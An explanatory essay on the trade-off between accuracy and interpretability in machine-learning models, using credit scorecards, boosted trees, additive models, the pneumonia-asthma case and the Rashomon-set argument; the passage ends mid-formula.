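# Explainability and accuracy in model choice, and why developers may not understand their own models

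## Models, accuracy and what it means to understand a model

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction. A computer sets the numbers inside the model by working through past cases. Accuracy is how well the predictions match what later happens. Explainability is how far people can tell why the model made a particular prediction. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to estimate who will fall ill, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. Developers often have to choose between a model simple enough for people to understand and a more complex one that may predict better.

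People predicted outcomes by adding up points before computers existed. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces the method at least to Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate whether they would succeed on parole. Doctors still estimate stroke risk with CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A panel of experts picked those points, according to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), but software can now learn such points from data.

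### One applicant, two models

Dana, an invented applicant, wants a line of credit secured on her home. The credit-scoring company FICO has released the records of about 10,000 real homeowners who applied for one. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the records, which contain 23 facts about each person and whether they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. Roughly half did, so the group is hard to sort.

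Liu and colleagues' program learned a scorecard from those records, a model that assigns whole-number points to a few conditions. Dana made her last credit inquiry four months ago. She has ten satisfactory credit accounts and an "external risk estimate" of 68 (higher is safer).

| Condition | Points | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Date of last credit inquiry missing from the file | −4 | 0 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 | 0 |
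| Satisfactory credit accounts: 12 or fewer | +2 | 2 |
| External risk estimate: 70 or less | +3 | 3 |
| External risk estimate: 79 or less | +3 | 3 |
| Total | | 8 |

A second table turns the total into a risk of default.

| Score | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (%) | 6.7 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 86.8 |

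Dana's 8 points mean a risk of 75.5 percent. If the lender refuses anyone above 55 percent, she gets no loan, and she can see what would have changed that. An external estimate of 71 would have taken off 3 points and brought her to 50 percent. Three more satisfactory accounts would have taken off only 2 points, and at 59.3 percent she would still have been refused.

Now suppose the lender scores her again with an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number: is the external estimate above 70, and if not, did she apply for credit this month, and so on. Training builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, a method called boosting. To score Dana, the software runs her record through all 500 trees, collects one small positive or negative number from each, adds them up and converts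 the sum into a probability. If the sum comes to 0.49, her risk is 1/(1 + e^(−0.49)), or 62 percent. (The 500 and the 0.49 are made up; the arithmetic is the usual one.)

The lender refuses her again. This time nobody can tell by inspecting the model what would have changed the result, though an employee could alter her record and run the model again.

### Training, test error and AUC

Training adjusts the numbers in a model until its predictions fit past cases. The software measures the misfit with a loss, which grows as predictions move away from outcomes. Liu and colleagues use the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Dana, whose predicted risk of default is 75.5 percent, would add 0.28 to the total loss if she defaulted and 1.41 if she repaid. Their program looks for a low total among cards with only a few lines and points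 between −5 and 5.

A low loss on the training cases proves little by itself, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can more or less memorize them. Developers therefore keep some records out of training and measure the error on those records. Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that when people weigh accuracy against interpretability, they usually mean this test error by "accuracy". Chen and colleagues split the FICO file into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been tested on once.

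One of the reported measures is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the FICO data, with the same yes-or-no inputs for each model, XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, scored 0.800, a single decision tree 0.771, and an additive model of the kind defined below 0.805. The scores varied by 0.02 or 0.03 from one test part to the next, so the gap between XGBoost and the additive model is too small to show which is better.

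AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks people, so a lender could halve every risk figure without changing the AUC. The lender needs to check separately whether the figures are calibrated, for example whether about three in four applicants given a risk of 75.5 percent default.

Held-out testing can miss failures that appear once a model is in use, because the test records normally come from the same pool as the training records. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of credit scores. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not make her more able to repay. If many borrowers do this, the model will become less accurate in use than it was in testing.

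### Scorecards, trees and additive models

An interpretable model is one whose own form is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The scorecard and the single small tree are two such forms. A tree cuts the population into boxes, such as "estimate of 70 or less, 12 or fewer accounts", and everyone in a box gets the same prediction. A third form, the generalized additive model or GAM, allows more flexibility:

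g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fp(xp)

Here x1 to xp are the inputs, E[y] is the expected outcome (for a loan, the probability of default), and b is a starting value. Each f is a curve that converts one input into a contribution. The link function g puts the probability on a scale where the contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The model is an ordinary logistic regression if every curve is a straight line, and a scorecard if every curve is a staircase with whole-number steps.

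*Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) gives a GAM for the same FICO data in full, as nineteen steps over eleven inputs. Its curve for the external risk estimate adds nothing to the risk score above 83, 0.26 from 75 to 83, 0.49 from 71 to 74, 0.62 from 64 to 70, and 0.81 at 63 or below. Dana's estimate is 68, so it adds 0.62 to her score regardless of her other inputs.

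That last condition is what separates a GAM from the 500 trees. If every tree in an ensemble tested only one input, adding up all the trees that use the external estimate would give a single curve, and the ensemble would be a GAM. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a model built on nearly this principle, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Training uses boosting, as for an ordinary ensemble, but works on one input at a time and cycles through the inputs in small steps. To score a person, the EBM looks up one number per input and adds them. It can also include some terms with two inputs, which a reader can still inspect as a grid. The trees in Dana's ensemble mix several inputs, so what her 68 contributes depends on the rest of her record, and no single curve can show it.

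### Source code and weights

Source code is the text that programmers write. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they determine what the finished model computes. In Dana's ensemble, the weights are the thresholds in the tests and the values at the ends of the branches. If each tree has eight end points, it also has seven tests, which makes 7,500 weights in all. Large neural networks have billions of weights.

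Developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not usually decide the final values of the weights, as Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. The code that trained the lender's ensemble would produce a model of pneumonia risk if someone ran it on hospital records. The code therefore contains almost no information about why the lender refused Dana. Training also set the points on her scorecard, but there are only five of them to read.

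### Three senses of understanding

Lipton separates several things that people mean when they call a model transparent. The most demanding, which he calls simulatability, is that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The scorecard easily meets this standard, and reading it reveals what is probably an accident of coding. Its second line applies to any value of 0 or less, and the FICO file uses the code −7 where a condition does not arise, for instance because there were no inquiries. As printed, the card therefore adds 2 points for having made no recent inquiries, just as it does for having made one this month. Anyone with the card and the file's documentation can find this.

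Dana's ensemble does better on this test than one might expect. If each path involves three comparisons, her score takes 1,500 comparisons and a long addition, which a patient clerk could finish in a day or two. The clerk would then have the right number but hardly understand the model. Lipton allows for this by distinguishing the size of the whole model from the length of one calculation. He also argues that no family of models is inherently readable, since a deep enough tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of such models, limits the depth of its trees so that people can follow them.

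A weaker sense of understanding is knowing what each part of a model does, which Lipton calls decomposability. A GAM with forty inputs is too big to hold in mind, but a loan officer can still look at one curve and object to it. This works only if the reader understands what the inputs mean. Six of Dana's eight points come from the external risk estimate, which Chen and colleagues describe as a consolidated version of other risk markers. The card shows how the estimate affects her score, but not how the estimate was produced. Weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

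Understanding how a model works is different from knowing why training produced that model rather than another. Lipton calls the second kind of knowledge algorithmic transparency, and he means something fairly modest by it. For a linear model, one can prove that training settles on a single solution, while for deep neural networks nobody could give such guarantees in advance. (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the same term to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny.) With scorecards, it is rather hard to explain why training produced one card and not another. When Liu and colleagues ran their program on mammogram records, the best twelve five-line cards had almost the same loss, and their test AUCs all lay between 0.849 and 0.862. One card subtracts points for an oval lesion, while another ignores oval lesions and adds a point for a lobular one. A doctor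 can follow either card completely without being able to give a good reason why the hospital uses that one.

A model can be clear in one of these senses and obscure in another, so "we understand our model" is an incomplete claim unless the developers say which sense they mean.

### Three sources of opacity

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow it. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons for this. A company or a state may keep the model secret. The people affected may lack the technical skill to read it. Or computation over very many variables at once may not match the way people reason, in which case even skilled people with full access cannot follow the model.

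Secrecy alone can make even a simple model a black box to consumers, as credit scores show. FICO has reported that it trains its credit models with logistic regression, and Lipton notes that the company named interpretability as a reason. The models may well be simple, but the exact calculation behind a consumer's score is proprietary. According to Chen and colleagues, a consumer may instead see praise for using little credit next to a warning that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. She cannot tell from this whether to borrow more or less.

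Publishing the code removes only part of the secrecy, because an outsider also needs the weights to recompute Dana's score. Publishing both removes the secrecy, but Dana still needs the skill to read them or an expert to do it for her. It does not reduce the mismatch, which the developers already faced before anything was public. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that computing specialists, too, often cannot work out why an AI system gave the answer it did.

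Opacity also depends on the person. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, describes a system as opaque to a particular person at a particular time when that person does not know the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's role. The teller who types in Dana's record needs to know what the fields mean, while a developer looking for a fault needs to know the thresholds inside the trees, which would not help Dana.

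### The choice a developer faces

The lender's developers have to choose between the two models. In the usual description of this choice, which Grote and Buchholz give, the model that predicts best is opaque and the one people can read predicts less well. They add that this is a true trade-off only if no available model does well on both counts and neither option is plainly better overall. They think a clear statement of what the model is for and where people will use it often settles which one to choose.

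There are three main answers. One is to use whichever model does best on held-out data and justify the choice by those results. Another is to require a model that people can read, at least where a wrong decision does serious harm, and to search hard for one that predicts just as well. The third is to keep the complex model and add post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, explains each prediction after training. Dana's refusal would then still come from the 500 trees, but she would also get a short list of the inputs that counted most against her.

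## The case for choosing the most accurate model

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for choosing whichever model predicts best in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He wrote that most statisticians assume a formula for how nature produces the data, such as a straight-line relation plus random noise, and then estimate the numbers in the formula. A minority, which he put at 2 percent, treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on new cases. Breiman came to share the minority's view during thirteen years as a consultant.

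One of Breiman's projects was for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The team had seven years of daily readings of more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large linear regressions, added squares and products of the variables that seemed to matter, and tested the model on the last two years of data. It raised too many false alarms, and Breiman considered the project a failure. Another project was to determine from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. The standard formulas were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length, so the team wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the known signs of chlorine and trained a decision tree on the answers. The tree was right 95 percent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

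### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Breiman liked decision trees because people could read them. He once used a large one to show a group of Colorado judges what delayed criminal trials, and as he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known which district was slow. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

He gave his own preferred method, the random forest, the opposite grades. A forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each on a slightly altered copy of the training data and with some random choice of inputs at each split, and combines their predictions by vote. It made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets he reported, but he gave it an F for interpretability because nobody can follow 100 trees at once. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler explanations are better.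 He held that accurate prediction generally requires more complex methods, because a simple formula imposed on a complex system, such as a patient or a market, loses some of the information in the data.

Breiman advised choosing an accurate model first and then trying to understand it, partly because a readable model that predicts badly can mislead its readers. One of his examples used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient survives is wrong for 20.6 percent of them. Logistic regression on 19 facts about each patient was wrong for 17.4 percent of held-out cases, and a random forest for 12.3 percent. The regression was easy to read but could have misled a doctor. Its weights singled out variables 7 and 11, yet a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9 percent of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. To find out which variables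 the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled one at a time and counted the extra errors. This pointed to variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 percent.

The sample is small, and the gap between the two methods is about eight patients. But the example suggests that a readable model is not always the more informative one.

### What an additive model can miss

A simple formula can lose accuracy even when there are only four possible cases. Suppose two drugs, A and B, each cure a disease but cancel each other out when a patient takes both, so she recovers if she takes exactly one. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. The variable A is 1 if she takes drug A and 0 if not, B is defined the same way for drug B, and a model predicts recovery whenever its score is above zero.

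| A | B | Recovers? | Score: −0.5 + A + B | Score: −0.5 + A + B − 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |

The additive score gets three of the four cases right, and no choice of numbers can do better. Let b be the score with neither drug, and let the drugs add p and q. To get every case right, b and b + p + q must both be zero or less, while b + p and b + q must both be above zero. But each pair sums to 2b + p + q, which cannot be both above zero and zero or less. Replacing the straight lines with curves, as in a GAM, does not help, because a curve over a yes-or-no input has only two values. Adding the term −2AB, which is nonzero only when both drugs are present, lets the score get all four cases right.

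Ordinary training would do even worse than three out of four. If the four cases are equally common, half of the patients on drug A recover, as do half of those not on it, and the same holds for drug B. Analyzed separately, the drugs appear to have no effect, and a logistic regression without the extra term would give every patient a 50 percent chance of recovery.

Still, the repaired formula is readable, and so is a tree that tests first for one drug and then for the other. Exclusive-or therefore counts against purely additive models but not against interpretable models in general. A model that is both accurate and readable is harder to build when there are many possible combinations and nobody knows which ones matter. The 23 facts in Dana's credit file make 253 pairs and 1,771 triples. Breiman notes that with 30 inputs, products of up to four inputs give about 40,000 terms. A boosted ensemble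 can pick up useful combinations without a person listing them, but if hundreds of them matter, any model that includes them all will be hard to read.

It is unclear how often complex models are more accurate than simple ones on real tabular data. On the FICO records, XGBoost did no better than an additive model. Responding to Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that noisy tabular data usually allow many models that perform about equally well, some of them simple.

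### Images and language

Breiman's claim is much stronger for images and text, where a single input means almost nothing alone. A dark pixel in the middle of a picture may belong to a 4, a 7 or a smudge, depending on the pixels around it. Moving the digit slightly to one side changes many of the inputs but not the answer. The effect of a word also depends on the words around it. Among the phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", the negative ones contain either "not" or "bad" but not both, which is another example of exclusive-or.

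Nobody could write out all the combinations of inputs in an image. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, has about 150,000 inputs and more than 11 billion pairs of inputs, and a useful pattern such as the outline of an ear involves far more than two. A deep network doesn't need a list of combinations because it works in layers. Each unit in the first layer combines a few nearby pixels, for example to detect a short edge, and the network reuses the same unit across the image. Later layers combine edges into corners and curves, and those into larger shapes. Training sets the weights in every layer together, so the developers don't have to specify which combinations to look for.

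Buijsman (2023) observes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that people recognize cats easily and can tell when someone else has identified one correctly, but find it very hard to state rules that define what a cat looks like. Programmers turned to machine learning largely because of this difficulty.

The results support this. Breiman cited a system from the 1990s that read handwritten digits with an error of 0.7 percent, close to the human limit. It did so by averaging over 1,000 trees built on thousands of small geometric features. D'Amour (2021) writes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that progress in vision and language since then has come from searching increasingly complex families of models. Rudin rejects the Occam dilemma for most tabular data but agrees that enormously complex neural networks dominate both fields.

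### London's argument from medicine

Some opaque models have already earned trust through their results. AlphaFold 2, a neural network, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data suggest that a large share of the predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing the next prediction, at least as a close approximation.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors often rely on treatments without understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. They justified these treatments by the fact that patients got better. Acting on a theory without such evidence has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing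 as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong.

London also doubts that doctors' reasoning is as open as critics of black boxes suppose. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment using judgment that colleagues often cannot inspect. A less accurate model leads to more missed diagnoses and needless tests. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless it gives patients some other benefit that makes up for those errors.

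He adds that interpreting a model can tempt people to misuse it. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. A doctor who knows this still doesn't know what to do about it, because the model picks up associations, which may not be causes.

The Vector Institute's *Machine Learning Interpretability* paraphrases an example from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who expressed the same intuition as a choice between a black-box machine surgeon that cures 90 percent of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 percent. Choosing the human means ten fewer cures in every hundred operations. The example is persuasive partly because Hinton stipulates the cure rates, whereas a hospital choosing between two models may have only their scores on old records.

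Buijsman objects that London compares the wrong things. Lithium is a treatment, while a diagnostic model makes or supports a decision. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it to a particular patient, for example because it helped people with similar symptoms in trials. Another doctor can check that reason. If a black-box model picks the treatment, the reason for choosing it may be unknown as well as how it works.

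London can partly answer this objection, because the doctor's reason also relies on a track record, and someone who uses a well-tested model can cite one too. But the user cannot point to the features of this patient that led to the recommendation. Buijsman concedes that people may trust their doctors mainly because the doctors are so often right, in which case this loss would matter less than it first appears.

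### Krishnan's argument about ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a distinct black-box problem. She argues that people who ask for interpretability usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and that treating interpretability as the goal makes them overlook other ways to achieve those aims.

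Many philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can describe the process. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends a version of this view, called reliabilism, for algorithms. If this view is right, a lender can be justified in relying on a well-tested ensemble that no employee can follow. Krishnan also doubts that following the computation would supply a justification. She compares it to asking a person why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper).

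According to Krishnan, people can look for discrimination in a model's outcomes and training data. Without reading the 500 trees, Dana's lender could compare refusal rates and errors for men and women, check whether the past records under-represent one group, and test the model on invented applicants who differ only in sex.

Krishnan's third case is a disagreement between a model and a person, where knowing which indicators the model tracks is helpful. If a doctor and a model reach the same diagnosis from different indicators, their agreement is stronger evidence than if both had relied on the same ones. Developers can often find out which indicators a model tracks by testing it, without following its steps.

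Buijsman accepts much of this but finds the substitutes weaker for single cases. Software can flag an applicant as unlike anyone in the training data, but the flag does not show whether the model handled her case sensibly. Two people who use the same indicators and still disagree ask each other for reasons. If a doctor and a model disagree in this way, a list of indicators does not show which of them weighed the indicators better.

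Krishnan accepts that interpretability may be necessary for scientific discovery or for winning public acceptance, and she does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, continue her line of argument. They argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing inside an algorithm than on understanding why its decision is correct. This weakens the case for requiring readable models, but it also implies that a good test score is not enough.

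### From test results to use

Breiman, London and Krishnan all rely on measured performance, so their arguments depend heavily on whether a model performs as well on the people it will be used on as it did on the test data. Grote and Buchholz point out that any guarantee about a model's predictions depends on having enough data that is representative of the setting where the model will be used.

London's comparison with drugs slightly overstates how well models are tested. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the drug by chance, follow both groups and compare outcomes they named in advance, which shows the drug's effect. Developers more often test a model on held-out records, which shows how well it predicts for patients like those in the existing records, under the care those patients received. This does not show whether patients fare better once doctors see the predictions.

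A model's inputs also vary between hospitals, unlike the chemical in a pill, because they depend on the local scanners and on how the staff keep records. D'Amour reports that medical imaging models with nearly the same test accuracy could differ considerably in how well they worked with a different type of camera. London himself notes that about half of the drugs that enter the last phase of trials fail there. By that standard, a model that has only a good score on held-out records is like a drug that has not yet entered that phase.

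London responds by demanding better testing. He would restrict each model to the tasks for which someone has shown that it works, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would first test the model on data from several settings, then run a prospective trial against current care, and hospitals would keep auditing it after that. D'Amour also recommends stress tests, such as blurring the images or changing the time of day in a medical record, to see whether the prediction changes when it should not.

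This reply has some merit, because readable models need the same checks. A loan officer can follow every line of a scorecard without knowing whether it will work in the next town. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* therefore treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it hinders efforts to make models work in new settings or keeps doctors from using them to make good decisions.

But stress tests find only the failures somebody thought to test for, and monitoring depends on outcomes that may come late or never. Dana's lender has to wait up to two years to see whether a borrower falls behind, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the ensemble is wrong about applicants like Dana, the lender's records will not show it unless the lender makes some loans against the model's recommendation.

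## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Held-out testing can miss a model's faults, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people find them more easily in a model they can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that where a wrong decision can do serious harm, developers should build an interpretable model instead of adding explanations to a black box. She also argued that they will rarely lose accuracy this way, at least on tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning. If she were wrong about accuracy, London's objection about missed diagnoses would apply in full.

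### The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one set of records, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers still decided not to try the network on patients, because a less accurate model made of readable rules included the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

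Patients with asthma did die less often, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. But a hospital that used the model's prediction of low risk to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their death rate. Testing on held-out records could not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care too, and a model that reproduced the pattern was more accurate on them.

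The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma column, but they worried more about what else the network might have learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, it might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

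Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with some two-input terms on 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly above boosted trees (0.849), a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two effects the original team had not noticed. A strange heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the file had no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled it had apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

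A developer can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or making it positive. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls zero a conservative choice, since asthmatic patients arguably face a higher risk than average. Either repair will probably lower the model's score on the old records, because the pattern holds in those records. Whether that matters depends on how the model is used. In a talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as correct for a health insurer but not for decisions about treatment.

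The readable models made the same mistake that the black box probably made, so the case shows only that such mistakes are easier to find in a readable model. *GAM Changer* (2021) similarly reports that XGBoost and random forests trained on these records share an age pattern with the GAM, but that the pattern is harder to detect in them. A developer could test a black box by switching asthma on and off in a patient's record and watching the prediction change, and with 46 inputs could try each one in turn. But as with Dana's 500 trees, the result would depend on the rest of the patient's record, so no single test would show how the model treats an input across all patients.

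### Scorecards and manholes

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), doubted that accuracy requires complexity before Rudin did, and said so in a reply to Breiman's 2001 paper. As Rudin recounts, Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test data, and that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for tabular data with uncertain outcomes.

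Rudin came to this view through a project she joined in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by showing simple models to the power company's engineers, whose comments exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how they were produced. The most accurate models at the end of this process were sparse, meaning they used few inputs. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a talk she gave to that society of analytics professionals, adds that the engineers could not make sense of earlier black-box recommendations.

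Rudin reports that boosting and other complex methods never improved on logistic regression in her project, and the engineers could correct the data only because they could follow the models. This is her own account, however, and better data would help a complex model too.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set is the collection of these good models:

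{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the training loss of model f, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is how much extra loss a developer will accept. If the best tree gets 28 percent of the training cases wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 29 percent wrong.

The models in such a set can differ greatly. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of model on the FICO credit data. Boosted trees had a test accuracy of 72.3 percent and logistic regression 73.1 percent. Scrambling the external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 percent but the logistic regression's by only 2 percent. Two lenders could therefore use similarly accurate models and refuse Dana for different reasons.

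Rudin claimed that some of these models will be simple. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr turned this claim into a theorem about a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class could be all linear models, and the simpler class those with only a few whole-number weights. The distance between two models measures how much their predictions differ.

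The proof packs the Rashomon set of the complex class with non-overlapping balls, each containing all the models within a distance δ of the model at its centre. A larger set has room for more balls.

The first assumption is that the loss is smooth, so models with similar predictions have similar losses. Suppose the losses of two models differ by no more than the distance between them, and let the radius of each ball, δ, be 0.005. If the model at the centre of a ball has a loss within 0.015 of the best, every model in the ball has a loss within 0.02 of the best. With ε set to 0.02, the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set.

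The second assumption is that every good complex model has a model from the simple class within δ of it. Each ball then contains a simple model, and these models are all different because the balls do not overlap. If 40 balls fit, there are at least 40 simple models nearly as accurate as the best complex one. Models from a small class also tend to do about as well on new cases as in training, according to standard learning theory.

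Both assumptions can fail. The simple models may all be clustered in one part of the complex class, far from the good ones. This happens with the two drugs that cancel each other out, because no additive model comes close to the correct formula. The loss isn't smooth if a developer simply counts errors, because moving a risk estimate from 49.9 to 50.1 percent can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

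The approximation assumption also matters more than the size of the set. It already places a simple model near the best complex one, and smoothness makes that simple model accurate. A larger set only adds more such models, which makes one easier to find. The size of the set matters more in another of the paper's theorems. If 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 will include a good one with a probability above 99 percent, but if only 0.1 percent are good, the sample has to be about ten times as large. These figures are only an illustration because, as the paper notes, nobody chooses simple models at random.

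The theory therefore gives developers a reason to look for a simple model but no guarantee of finding one. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first as an easy test. If very different methods score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is more likely to succeed.

### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets mainly to noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, one of two borrowers with the same credit file may lose her job and default.

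Suppose a classifier is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and noise then flips each outcome with probability r. The classifier is now wrong if it was right and the outcome flipped, which has probability (1 − e)r, or if it was wrong and the outcome stayed the same, which has probability e(1 − r). Its new error rate is the sum, r + (1 − 2r)e. The table compares a complex model with a simple one. Without noise, the complex model is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the simple one in 8 percent.

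| Flip rate r | Complex model's error | Simple model's error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 11.6% | 16.4% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 30.8% | 33.2% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 40.4% | 41.6% | 1.2 |

Noise shrinks the gap and makes it harder to measure. If a developer tests each model on a separate sample of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point without noise and 2.1 points at a flip rate of 0.3. The 6-point gap without noise is therefore unmistakable, but the 2.4-point gap with noise could easily be luck. To be as sure of the smaller gap as of the larger one, the developer would need about 29 times as many cases.

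*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise also affects training. Noise makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, so a complex model is more likely to fit accidents of the training data. The developer notices that the model does worse on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models are close to the best. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, shallower trees did best in cross-validation. They cite estimates that between 8 and 38.5 percent of the labels in real data sets are wrong. They admit that their experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets better than their proofs do.

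The complex model is still more accurate when outcomes are noisy, though. At a flip rate of 0.3, it makes 2,400 fewer mistakes per 100,000 decisions, a difference that a lender with enough records could detect. The true gap depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded 30 percent of the outcomes wrongly, the complex model is still 6 points more accurate about what really happened. If the flips come from events in people's lives, such as losing a job, the true gap is 2.4 points.

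Rudin contrasts noisy problems with those where the input practically settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She thinks this is why huge neural networks dominate image and language tasks but have made little difference to predictions of crime or loan default. Image tasks can also be noisy, since a mammogram doesn't settle whether a woman will develop breast cancer years later. According to INFORMS, Rudin's team found that a widely used black-box model for this task relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well.

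Even for ordinary photographs, Rudin favours networks that are partly readable. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was adapted from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the layers that compute the similarity are too complex to follow.

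### How programs find good simple models

Breiman gave decision trees a B for prediction. Rudin thinks the grade fits CART, the program Breiman helped write in 1984, rather than decision trees in general. CART is greedy, meaning it chooses the split that helps most at each step, without looking for the best tree overall.

The two drugs show how a greedy search can fail. Suppose the four combinations are equally common, and a program looks for the tree with the lowest value of

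fraction misclassified + λ × number of leaves

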